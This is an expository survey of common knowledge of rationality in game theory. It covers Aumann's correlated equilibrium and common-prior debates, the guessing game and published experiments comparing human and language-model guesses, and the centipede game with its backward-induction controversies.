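According to Aumann, the paradox is illusory. Ann draws conclusions about Bob from the information that leads her to her choice, not from the choice itself, and she keeps that information when she considers doing something else. When she plans to swerve and asks what driving on would bring, she still thinks there is an even chance that Bob will swerve, so her expected payoff from driving on is 3.5, not 7.

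This answer depends on assuming that Ann's beliefs about Bob stay fixed while she compares her own actions. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, lists this among the theorem's requirements besides Bayes rationality. In Savage's theory of individual choice, the uncertain events do not depend on what the person does, so the difficulty does not arise.

In *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, Frahm (2016) argues that the assumption contradicts the rest of the model. Frahm points out that the players choose strategies, which assign an action to each cell of their partition. They cannot be choosing the state, since Ann might then choose one and Bob another. Anyone who learned the true state would know what every player does there. Frahm concludes that the players know each other's strategies, and asks why Bob should keep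 his strategy if Ann changes hers.

Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma with a lawyer. Each prisoner can deny or confess. They serve one year each if both deny and four years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. They sit together with the lawyer, who will announce their testimonies in court, so each can check what the other is going to say. If each confesses exactly when the other does, either both deny or both confess. They therefore deny, which gives them one year each instead of four. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because confessing is better for each prisoner if the other's testimony is fixed. Frahm proves more generally that players who are always right about how the others would respond cannot choose their strategies independently.

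However, the lawyer changes the game by letting each prisoner respond before either testimony is final. In Aumann's model, Ann knows what Bob does at each state, but not how he would react if she departed from her strategy. He might not notice and so not react, in which case he would be wrong about her. The proof rules this out by requiring that the players would still be right about each other if one of them changed strategy. Frahm agrees that the contradiction disappears if players can be wrong, and that prisoners without the lawyer would then normally confess. But he adds that such players can be perfectly rational and still not reach an equilibrium, because they may guess wrong about each other.

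### A zero-sum game that both players expect to win

Aumann also considered players with different priors. The proof still works, except that each player's inequalities now hold only for that player's own probabilities. The result is a subjective correlated equilibrium, which is far less restrictive than the ordinary kind. Aumann illustrates the difference with a zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. The table gives Ann's payoffs.

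| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Ann: middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Ann: bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Ann can guarantee herself at least 1 by choosing top, and Bob can limit his loss to 1 by choosing left. The value of the game is therefore 1. With a common prior, the only correlated equilibrium is for Ann to choose top and Bob to choose left.

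Suppose that both players are sure that Ann will choose middle or bottom and Bob will choose centre or right. Ann's prior gives probability 1/3 to each of the two cells in which she wins 9, and 1/6 to each of the two in which she loses 9. Bob's prior reverses these probabilities. Whether Ann is about to choose middle or bottom, she thinks she has a two in three chance of winning, so she expects (⅔ × 9) − (⅓ × 9) = 3. She would expect 2 from top and −3 from switching between middle and bottom. Likewise, Bob expects 3 from his choice, 2 from left and −3 from the remaining column.

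Both players are Bayes rational, and their rationality is common knowledge. Each expects to win 3, although their winnings always add up to zero. In effect, they are betting 9 on which cell they will land in. Ann puts her chance of winning at 2/3, Bob puts Ann's chance at 1/3, and both estimates are common knowledge. If they had a common prior, the agreement theorem would rule out this disagreement.

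Almost any game allows such optimism. An action is weakly dominated if some other action never does worse and sometimes does better. Aumann notes that a two-player game with no weakly dominated actions has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which both players expect payoffs as close as you like to their highest possible payoffs. In Chicken, each driver can start out almost certain of driving on while the other swerves. Both may then drive on and crash, although each was rational and expected a payoff of nearly 7. With a common prior, they could not both have thought a crash so unlikely and their own success so likely.

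Aumann saw the weakness of these conclusions as a reason to keep the common prior. But *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that anything can happen without it. Common knowledge of rationality still excludes some actions. It allows only the rationalizable actions, which are those that remain after repeatedly removing actions that are never a best response.

### Should players have a common prior?

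Aumann acknowledged that the common prior was the only part of the model that did not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. Savage had treated probabilities as just as personal as utilities, which measure how much a person likes each outcome. Economists readily let utilities differ between people, so it may seem odd that they insist on common probabilities.

Aumann replied that utilities express personal tastes, while some judgements of probability are better than others. People criticise one another for wishful thinking, and they ask experts how likely something is but not what to like. He saw no rational basis for two people who have always had the same information to hold different probabilities. Assuming a common prior also lets economists study the effects of differences in information separately from other differences in opinion.

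The economist Stephen Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, also asked why economists let utilities differ between people but assume common prior probabilities. According to Hédoin, Morris found most of the usual defences of this assumption merely pragmatic. One of them is that a theorist who could give people any priors could explain any behaviour. Hédoin replies that a theorist who can give people any preferences has much the same freedom, yet economists allow preferences to differ. This reply answers the pragmatic defence but doesn't address Aumann's argument about expert advice.

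The economist Faruk Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, asked what the prior represents. It might describe beliefs the players actually held before they received their private information, but the Bayesian approach doesn't require people to start with the same beliefs. Under this interpretation, Ann would also have had to assign a probability to her own future action. In the three-state model, she would have thought there was a one in three chance that she would drive on, although the decision was hers to make.

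Alternatively, there may have been no earlier time, and the model may just describe what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Then nobody holds the prior as a belief. At state 1, Ann gives probability one half to each of states 1 and 2, and Bob gives one half to each of states 1 and 3, but neither gives one third to each of the three states. The assumption of a common prior and the conclusion about correlated equilibrium both refer to those probabilities of one third, so Gul argued that neither can be interpreted in this case.

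Aumann replied in the same year and, in Hédoin's reconstruction, treated the earlier stage as hypothetical. He assumes that players with the same information have the same probabilities, and that they update by Bayes' rule when they learn something. If all their private information were taken away, they would know the same things and so have the same probabilities. When they got their information back, Bayes' rule would lead from these shared probabilities to their present beliefs. Aumann argued that this stage need not have taken place, because axiomatic arguments in general rely on artificial situations.

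Hédoin objects that the reply is circular, since the assumption that people with the same information have the same probabilities restates the common prior assumption. This seems right, because although the common prior follows from Aumann's view of rationality, someone who rejects that view has no reason to accept the assumption the reply starts from.

A better answer to Gul's complaint that the prior has no meaning is to characterise versions of the common prior assumption for situations without an earlier stage, as Bonanno and Nehring (1996) set out to do in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*. Dov Samet found a test of the assumption that needs only the players' present beliefs, and it works well in the three-state model. Suppose the true state is 1, and take the event that both drivers swerve. Ann gives it probability 1/2. Bob thinks she is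 equally likely to be swerving, which would make her probability 1/2, or driving on, which would make it 0, so he expects it to be 1/4. Ann expects Bob's expectation to be 3/8. Continuing in this way gives 5/16, then 11/32, and the numbers approach 1/3, which is the prior probability of the event. Starting with Bob's probability leads to the same limit.

Samet proved that the players' beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when the order of the players never affects such limits. In the zero-sum game the order does matter, because the limit for the event that Ann wins is 2/3 if we start with her probability and 1/3 if we start with Bob's. The common prior is therefore a meaningful condition on what people believe now, even if nobody ever held that prior. Samet's proof does not settle whether rational people must satisfy this condition.

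Harsanyi thought that rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities, because rationality determines which probabilities are right. Hédoin accepts that this may hold for a lottery but doubts that it holds for other people's choices. Even if there were a rational method for choosing a prior, the right probabilities for what Bob will do would depend on Bob's own beliefs. Ann could therefore rely on the method only if she thought that Bob used it too, and she couldn't learn that from the method.

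Hanson (2006) argues for common priors by asking where priors come from. If Ann's beliefs about the origin of her prior are consistent with that prior, she must think that it would have been different only if the chances of the events in question had been different too. She must also think that variations in Bob's prior otherwise have nothing to do with how likely those events are. Bob must think the same with the roles reversed, so Hanson concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior. But two people can also disagree about where their priors came from.

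Hédoin suggests that common priors may come from a shared culture, an idea the economist Herbert Gintis proposed earlier. If it is common knowledge that Ann and Bob belong to the same community, and its members share a prior about how people there behave, Aumann's theorem applies to them even if they would disagree about outsiders. Gintis compares a social norm to a choreographer who gives each person a part, much as the friend does with the cards. On this account, Aumann's theorem applies better to two drivers who learned the same rules of the road than to two strangers with no shared customs.

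## The guessing game: common knowledge of rationality without a common prior

If players need not share a prior, common knowledge of their rationality limits them to the rationalizable actions. In Chicken this excludes no action, because each action is a best response to the other. In the guessing game it can exclude every number except 0.

In the guessing game, many players each name a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' numbers, and each aims for two thirds of the average. Economists also call the game a beauty contest, after a passage from 1936 in which John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average preference. Readers therefore had a better chance of winning if they guessed what the others, who were also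 guessing, would pick.

*A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) distinguishes games in which a player's payoff falls with distance from the target from games in which the closest player wins a fixed prize and the rest get nothing. The payoff rule makes a large difference to what rational players may do.

### From 100 down to 0

Suppose the payoff falls with distance, and the group is so large that one player's number hardly moves the average. Even if everybody else names 100, the target is 66.7, so Ann does better with 66.7 than with any higher number. She can see this without knowing anything about the others. If she also knows that they are rational, she knows that none of them will name more than 66.7, so the target is at most 44.4. Each further level of knowledge lowers the limit by another third.

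| Round | Highest number left | What Ann must know, besides being rational herself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | Nothing about the others |
| 2 | 44.4 | The others are rational |
| 3 | 29.6 | The others know that everyone is rational |
| 4 | 19.8 | The others know that everyone knows that everyone is rational |
| *k* | 100 × (2/3)ᵏ | *k* − 1 levels of such knowledge |

The limit falls below 1 after twelve rounds but does not reach 0 in any finite number of rounds. Common knowledge of rationality justifies every round, and only 0 survives them all. If the rules allow only whole numbers, 1 survives too, because when everyone else names 1, the target is two thirds, which is closer to 1 than to 0.

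The public events of the basic model give a shorter argument that everyone names 0. Suppose rationality is common knowledge, and let *h* be the highest number that any player names at any state in the smallest public event around the true state. The player who names *h* considers only states in that event possible, and so is sure that nobody names more than *h* and that the target is at most 2*h*/3. Because the player is rational, *h* is at most 2*h*/3, so *h* must be 0. The argument does not use the players' priors, so Ann and Bob would both name 0 even if their priors were very different.

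It is harder to infer what a player knows from the number she names. If Ann is rational and names 40, she must think the others could average about 60, so she does not have the knowledge required for round 3. But if she names 0, she may have gone through every round, or she may only believe that the others like small numbers.

### When only the winner gets a prize

Most of the experiments described below reward only the player closest to the target, which makes the first round of elimination much weaker. If Ann believes everybody else will name 100, the target is still about 66.7, but she expects to win the whole prize with 90 just as she would with 67, because both are closer to the target than 100. So 90 is a best response to that belief, and so is 99. With three or more players and only whole numbers allowed, the first round removes only 100, the second only 99, and so on, so it takes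 99 rounds to leave only 1.

Ann has a reason to prefer 67 to 90, since 67 never does worse and sometimes does better. But this matters to her only if she thinks the others might name numbers for which 67 does better, and her rationality does not imply that she believes this.

When only two players compete for a single prize, the target is two thirds of the midpoint between their numbers, so it lies closer to the lower number, and whoever named that number wins. A player who names 0 therefore always wins or ties, which makes 0 weakly dominant. A player can work this out without predicting what the other will do, so an answer of 0 reveals nothing about the player's beliefs. If the payoff instead fell with distance from the target, Ann's best response would be half of Bob's number, and her beliefs would matter again.

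### Rationalizable actions and what players know

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately introduced rationalizable actions in 1984. These are the actions that survive repeated rounds of removal, in which an action stays only if it is a best response to some belief about the other players' remaining actions. Bernheim and Pearce required each player to treat the other players' choices as independent of one another.

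Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, matched each round to a level of knowledge, as in the table above. They proved that if a player is rational and has *l* levels of knowledge about everyone's rationality, the player's action survives *l* + 1 rounds. Under common knowledge of rationality, it survives all of them. Conversely, they showed that every action that survives all the rounds is a best response to some beliefs consistent with common knowledge of rationality, so common knowledge of rationality alone cannot rule out any more actions.

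In this result, a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated, like the competitor in Aumann's example who expects two managers from the same business school to act alike. Adding common knowledge that the players choose independently gives Bernheim and Pearce's version, which can exclude more actions when there are at least three players. In the guessing game with distance-based pay, both versions exclude every guess except 0.

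Tan and Werlang use "knowledge" to mean certainty, which can be mistaken. Their theorem therefore applies to each player separately. If Ann is rational and certain of the whole chain, she names 0, even if Bob has never thought about the game and names 50.

Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel reached the same set of actions in 1987 by removing the common prior from Aumann's model. They showed that if every player is rational at every state but priors may differ, the possible actions are exactly the rationalizable ones, with linked choices allowed. This explains why subjective correlated equilibrium was so permissive in Chicken, where both actions are rationalizable, and why dropping the common prior makes no difference in the guessing game.

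### What people choose

Rosemarie Nagel published the pioneering experiment in 1995, with groups of 15 to 18 undergraduates. Their first answers averaged 36.7 when the target was two thirds of the average, and 27.1 when it was half, according to *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025). Nobody named 0 in either version, and only 6 per cent named a number below 10. When the same groups played again after seeing the results, their numbers moved towards 0. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), 72 students at the University of Virginia played the two-thirds version. Their first proposals averaged 36.6, almost the same as in Nagel's experiment.

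Nagel and other economists explained such answers by level-k reasoning. Level-0 players do not think about the others, and economists usually assume that they average 50. A level-1 player expects this average and names 33.3. A level-2 player expects everybody else to be at level 1 and names 22.2, and a level-3 player names 14.8. Each player from level 1 up responds correctly to a belief about the others, but that belief is often wrong because it assumes that everybody else stops exactly one step earlier.

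A level-2 player is thus rational and certain that the others are rational, but does not think that they are certain of their opponents' rationality. The elimination argument gives such a player only an upper limit of 44.4. Level-k reasoning predicts exactly 22.2, but only by assuming that players start reasoning from 50.

Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by having students play in teams of two. Each student proposed a number and sent the teammate a message arguing for it, before seeing the teammate's number. Research assistants then searched the messages for the number where each student's reasoning started, and found one for 35 students. These starting points averaged 57.6, and only 13 were exactly 50. The assistants classed 11 students as level 0, and their proposals averaged 49.8. Three students identified 0 as the equilibrium, and eight used the elimination argument.

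The starting point matters because an answer of 38 fits no level in the standard model but is the level-1 answer for someone who starts from 57. A researcher who sees only the answers and can choose the starting point freely could assign most of them to several levels.

People also overlook the simpler argument for 0 in the two-player game. In a 2008 experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Nagel, which Alekseenko and colleagues summarise, only 10 per cent of the students named 0. Among people attending economics and psychology conferences on decision-making, 37 per cent did.

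### What language models choose

Some early chatbots played below level 1. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a three-player version of the game against GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and both models chose 50. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* also places its simulated agents between levels 0 and 1, below human subjects.

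Newer models usually name lower numbers. Alekseenko and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 16 versions of the game, asking each model 50 times per version. Their prompt gave the rules, the number of players and a description of the opponents, but did not mention money. The table shows the models' average answers in three versions with 18 players and a target of two thirds, next to the averages of people who played those versions in earlier experiments.

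| | Undergraduates of various faculties | First-year economics students | Game theory conference audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Two thirds of people's average | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

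A player who wants to beat Nagel's students should name about 24. The two GPT-4o models came close to that, while Llama missed by more than 20. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models are more sophisticated players than people, since most of the models' numbers are lower. By that standard, Llama looks the most sophisticated.

The models also seem to have wrongly predicted how economics students would play. All five chose higher numbers against these students than against undergraduates in general, although the real economics students had chosen lower numbers.

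Every model chose a lower number against the conference audience than against the economics students, which is consistent with predicting that game theorists would choose lower numbers. But the prompt also described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so the model may have chosen a lower number because it was playing the part of a game theorist. The answers can't separate this effect from the model's prediction of how game theorists would play.

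Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, avoided this problem by changing only the opponents. Kim asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to play against humans, against "other AI models" and against "AI models like you", 50 times each, without saying how many players there were. The answers of 21 models clearly depended on whether the opponents were human, and were typically 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven models showed no clear difference or an inconsistent one. Against all three kinds of opponent, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically named 50 and GPT-4.1 nano typically named 0, although humans rarely go that low.

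Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness and concludes that the models consider themselves more rational than other AI models, and other AI models more rational than people. The evidence for the difference between humans and AI is strong, but a belief that AI players name lower numbers is enough to explain it. The evidence that models rank themselves above other AI models is much weaker. In 13 of the 21 models, the typical answer was the same for "other AI models" and "AI models like you", and the average difference across all 21 was about one point.

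### Larger models

Alekseenko and colleagues also compared Llama models with different numbers of parameters, or adjustable values. Against undergraduates from various faculties, with a target of two thirds, the average guess was 53.0 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 38.7 for 3 billion, 42.5 for 8 billion, 34.1 for 70 billion and 17.7 for 405 billion. The researchers suggest that size may be a reliable proxy for sophistication.

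Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a less regular pattern in six Qwen 2.5 models. Guesses mostly fell as model size rose from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model, with 32 billion, guessed 44.44 whatever the randomness setting. Taking two thirds of 100 twice gives this number, but it is a good guess only if the others average about 67.

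The 3-billion-parameter model was the other exception. It averaged 0.91 when Teo ran it compressed to 4 bits per parameter, compared with 44.5 at 8 bits and 39.2 at 16. Level-k reasoning from a starting point of 50 would reach 0.91 at about level 10, but compression had only made the model's parameters less precise, so a low answer can come from a fault in the model.

Each of Teo's models also gave mostly one or two numbers, whereas people's answers are spread over several levels of reasoning. Increasing the models' randomness widened the spread around each model's usual answer but did not reproduce the human mix of levels. Copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a group of people, even when the averages match.

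### Memorised answers and replies to people

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that decades of published research describe the standard games, so the answers are probably in the models' training data. A model trained on text about the guessing game may have learned that the equilibrium is 0 and that people's guesses usually average in the thirties.

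Alekseenko and colleagues tried to disguise the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. In the version with undergraduates from various faculties, the average answers of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed by less than 1.5. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22.2 to 29.0, and Llama 4 Maverick now answered 0 every time. The game is still easy to recognize because the winner is the contestant closest to a fraction of the average, so stable answers do not rule out recall.

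Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort all 4,000 of the models' explanations, and more than half described a finite chain of two or more steps. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the explanation a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer.

The two-player version provides better evidence of recall. In this version, 0 is at least as good as any other number whatever the opponent does, but none of the 500 explanations included this simple argument. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.9 against a single conference attendee, so it named 0 almost every time. It seems to have applied the well-known answer for large groups, which takes a much longer argument to reach.

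*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures "iterative reasoning" with a two-player game that has a single prize, and gives higher scores to guesses closer to 0. A model can get the top score without reasoning about the other player's reasoning, either by working out that the lower number always wins or by reproducing a memorized answer of 0.

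A number well above 0 may be the better choice against people. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BehaviorBench* by having 20 models play against the recorded choices of people on MobLab, a platform for economic games. The models saw the group averages of any earlier rounds and tried to come closest to two thirds of the next average. The most successful, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17 per cent of their sessions. How good this is depends on group size, since the average member of a group of ten wins only one time in ten.

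GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, was joint first, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that does, won only 10 per cent. Claude Opus 5 won 16 per cent. More reasoning does not seem to help much if a model wrongly predicts how far the other players will reason.

Zhang and Sarkar built four games with unfamiliar rules or payoffs to separate reasoning from memory. In each game, every level of reasoning, up to nine or ten, leads to a different action. In one, five players sit in a ring, and each earns a bonus for naming a number exactly three below one neighbour's and a smaller bonus for naming a number exactly seven above the other's. The correct answers for levels 1 to 5 are 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15, so a model cannot find them by continuing a simple pattern.

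When the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, three of the four 2026 models tested (Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) chose the exact action in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in only 41 to 54 per cent, mostly because it stopped one step short, though its individual steps were usually correct. These models can therefore work out chains of best responses that they are unlikely to have memorised.

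This shows that the models can reason to a given depth, but in the guessing game a player has to judge the others' depth without being told. Zhang and Sarkar also had the models infer an opponent's depth from 30 past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy stayed at 80 per cent or more in one game but fell below 3 per cent in another, where two players divide a fixed amount by each naming a share.

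## The centipede game: common knowledge of rationality when players move in turn

In the guessing game, players choose without seeing each other's numbers. When players move in turn, one may see the other do something that common knowledge of rationality seemed to rule out, and must then decide what to believe. Game theorists have argued about this problem since the 1980s, mostly using the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981.

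### Solving the game from the end

Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to exit, which ends the game, or continue. The payoffs below are from a four-move version in Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998).

| Point | Whose turn | Ann's payoff from an exit here | Bob's payoff from an exit here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Bob | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody exits | | 6 | 5 |

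A player who continues loses 1 if the game ends at the next step. But if both always continue, they get 6 and 5, which is far better for both than the 2 and 1 they get if Ann exits immediately.

Backward induction solves the game by starting with the last move. At point 4, Bob gets 6 by exiting and 5 by continuing, so he exits. At point 3, Ann therefore expects 3 from continuing, so she exits to get 4. At point 2, Bob expects 3 from continuing, so he exits to get 4. At point 1, Ann expects 1 from continuing, so she exits to get 2, and the game ends at once. Adding more moves would not change this. Aumann acknowledged in 1992 that most people would say "if this is rationality, they want none of it".

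The method works for any finite game of perfect information, which means players move one at a time and see every earlier move. It prescribes a move at every point, including points the players never reach if they follow it. In the centipede game, Ann's prescribed move at point 3 is to exit, even though her prescribed move at point 1 already ends the game.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. He assumed that no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), it is enough to exclude ties that matter to the player whose turn it is.

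Each state of the world now specifies a strategy for each player, a plan for every point where they might have to move. A player is rational at a point if there is no other strategy that they know would give them a higher payoff from there on. This requirement is weaker than maximising expected payoff, so every Bayes rational player meets it. Aumann required players to be rational at all their points, even those they know play will not reach, and called this substantive rationality.

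The proof applies backward induction inside a public event. If rationality is common knowledge, both players are rational at every state in the smallest public event containing the true state. At each of these states, Bob's strategy is therefore to exit at point 4. Ann knows this because she considers no states outside the event possible. Since she is rational at point 3, her strategy at each of these states is to exit there. Bob knows this too, and the same reasoning shows that his strategy is to exit at point 2 and then that Ann's is to exit at point 1.

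A four-move game requires only three levels of knowledge. Ann must know that Bob is rational, that he knows she is, and that he knows that she knows he is. Each extra move requires one more level of the infinite chain that makes up common knowledge.

### What should Bob think if Ann continues?

Suppose Bob also knows everything Ann needs to know for this argument. He can then work out that she will exit at point 1. If she continues instead, either she is not rational or she lacks some of the knowledge he attributed to her. But the argument for exiting at point 1 depends on what Bob would do at point 2, which depends on how he explains her move.

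Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, described three explanations that Bob might adopt, and they work equally well with Aumann's payoffs. Bob might think that Ann is irrational and equally likely to exit or continue at point 3. Continuing then gives him (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 on average, more than the 4 he would get by exiting. He might instead think that Ann is rational but considers him irrational and hopes that he will continue at random. She would then continue at point 3 as well, so he should continue now and collect 6 at point 4. Only the third explanation gives him a reason to exit. In that case, he thinks that Ann is rational and is trying to make him believe that she isn't, so that he will continue and she can exit at point 3.

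The economist Philip Reny concluded that rationality cannot remain common knowledge once a player has left the backward-induction path. In his view, rationality can be common knowledge throughout a game only in trivial cases, where that path passes through every point. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri had made a similar argument.

The economist Ken Binmore drew a different conclusion in 1987. He accepted that players could begin with common knowledge of rationality, but denied that rational players must keep to their backward-induction strategies after someone has departed from the path. Ann may have a good reason to depart from the path by continuing if she thinks this might lead Bob to continue too. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker formalized the point by separating players' rationality from their plans for revising their beliefs after a surprise.

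Aumann replied that the assumption of common knowledge applies to the start of play. Ann and Bob can both know that play will not reach point 2 and still ask what a rational Bob would do there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several later versions of this defence, in which players are sure that everyone will be rational from now on, whatever has happened before. On this view, Bob treats point 2 as the start of a new game. This may be sensible after one unexpected move, but it is hard to defend if Ann has surprised him ten times in a row.

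In 1998 Aumann offered a second reply, which avoids the question of unreached points. For the centipede game, he assumed only common knowledge that players are rational at the points play actually reaches. Consider the furthest point that play reaches at any state in the smallest public event. If it were point 3, then at some state Bob continued at point 2 and Ann exited at point 3, giving him 3. But Bob knew at point 2 that play would go no further than point 3, so he knew that exiting would give him more, 4. The same reasoning excludes points 4 and 2, so Ann exits at point 1.

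In this proof Bob is never surprised, so nobody has to predict how he would react to a surprise. The proof does require his choice to be rational given what he knows when his turn comes. Aumann constructed an example in which play continues past two points if Bob's choice only has to be rational given what he knew before the game began. He also noted that the result does not extend to every game of perfect information.

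Binmore later accepted part of Aumann's position, arguing in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

### Two opposite theorems

At a round table in 1998, Aumann stated a theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern recalls in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that they were apparently using the same definitions. His 2001 analysis shows that both theorems are correct because Aumann and Stalnaker had different interpretations of what it means to be rational at a point "if play were to reach it".

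Halpern used a three-move game whose payoffs also appear in *Epistemic Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2012). Ann moves at points 1 and 3, and Bob moves at point 2. Each player gets 2 if Ann exits at point 1, 1 if Bob exits at point 2, 0 if Ann exits at point 3, and 3 if nobody exits. Under backward induction, both players therefore continue at every point. Four of the states in Halpern's model are relevant here.

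| State | Ann at point 1 | Bob at point 2 | Ann at point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exit | exit | continue |
| 2 | continue | exit | continue |
| 3 | continue | exit | exit |
| 4 | continue | continue | continue |

Ann always knows the true state. Bob does too, except that he cannot tell state 2 from state 3. The true state is 1, so Ann exits at once and both players get 2.

To judge a choice at a point that play does not reach, Halpern moves to the nearest state in which play does reach it. The players' strategies from that point on must stay the same, but their knowledge may change. If Ann continued at point 1, the state would become state 2. Bob would then think he might be in state 3, where continuing would give him 0. Since he would not know that continuing was better, he could rationally exit for 1. If he assigned state 3 a probability of at least two thirds, exiting would also maximise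 his expected payoff.

Ann knows that Bob would exit at point 2, so she is right to take 2 at point 1 instead of getting 1. If play reached point 3, the state would be 4, and she would rationally continue for 3. Both players are therefore rational at every point. At state 1 neither considers any other state possible, so their rationality is common knowledge, yet they do not reach the backward-induction outcome.

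Under Aumann's definition, Bob's choice at point 2 must be rational given what he knows at state 1. In that state he knows that Ann would continue at point 3, so exiting at point 2 would give him 1 when he could have 3. He is therefore irrational at point 2, and the example does not contradict Aumann's theorem.

Halpern found a condition that reconciles the two theorems. After a surprise, players may consider a continuation of the game possible only if they considered it possible before the surprise. Under this condition, common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction even when beliefs can change. Bob violates the condition because he was sure that Ann would continue at point 3, and stopped being sure when she surprised him at point 1.

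His new suspicion is strange in this game, because Ann's only sensible reason to continue at point 1 is that she hopes to get 3, and she would give that up by exiting at point 3. But common knowledge of rationality at the start does not rule out such suspicions, so Aumann's conclusion needs a further assumption about how people respond to surprises.

One such assumption is that Bob keeps believing in Ann's rationality for as long as her moves allow it, which game theorists call strong belief in rationality. Bob would then dismiss state 3, where Ann acts against her own interest. If Ann continued at point 1, he would infer that she expects him to continue and plans to exit at point 3, so he would exit at point 2. Ann would anticipate this and exit at point 1. Pacuit and Roy describe common strong belief in rationality as the basis for backward induction that most researchers now favour.

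### Players who are certain but can be wrong

Aumann's two theorems are about knowledge, which cannot be false. Ben-Porath's working paper, published in revised form in 1997, assumed only common certainty of rationality at the start of the game, meaning that each player assigns probability 1 to the other being rational, to the other assigning probability 1 to the first player's rationality, and so on. A player who sees something they had assigned probability zero may adopt any new belief consistent with what has happened.

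Ben-Porath proved that the outcomes consistent with this assumption are those that survive a particular kind of elimination. First, remove all the weakly dominated strategies, but only once. Then repeatedly remove every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, where the alternative may be a random mixture of strategies. In the four-move centipede game, each player has three plans that differ in their effects:

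| | Bob: exit at 2 | Bob: exit at 4 | Bob: never exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: exit at 1** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Ann: exit at 3** | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| **Ann: never exit** | 1, 4 | 3, 6 | 6, 5 |

Bob's plan never to exit is weakly dominated by exiting at point 4, which pays him more if Ann never exits and the same otherwise. Once that plan is eliminated, Ann's plan never to exit gives her 1 if Bob exits at point 2 and 3 if he exits at point 4. She does better in both cases by exiting at point 3 with probability three quarters and at point 1 with probability one quarter, which gives her 1.25 and 3.5 respectively, so her plan never to exit is eliminated too. The elimination then stops, because Bob's two remaining plans pay him the same if Ann exits at point 1, so neither is strictly better in every case. The game can therefore end at point 1, 2 or 3, but not later.

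To see how play can reach point 3, suppose Bob starts out certain that Ann expects him to exit at point 2 and will therefore exit at once. Ann is in fact certain that he will continue, so she continues. Bob wrongly concludes that she is irrational and gives her an even chance of continuing again. He therefore continues, and she exits at point 3 with a payoff of 4. Both players maximise their expected payoffs throughout, and each begins the game certain that the other is rational.

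Ben-Porath also showed that this cannot happen if the players have common certainty both of rationality and of the fact that nobody has given the true state probability zero. Ann then exits at once in a centipede game of any length. Bob violates the second condition at the start by giving probability zero to the strategy Ann is actually following. Ben-Porath's result is consistent with Aumann's 1998 theorem for the centipede game because the theorem assumes knowledge, and people who know something have not ruled out the truth.

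The backward-induction strategies also follow if the players are commonly certain that a slip of the hand is possible but unlikely at every point. Bob can then attribute Ann's first move to a slip and keep believing that she is rational.

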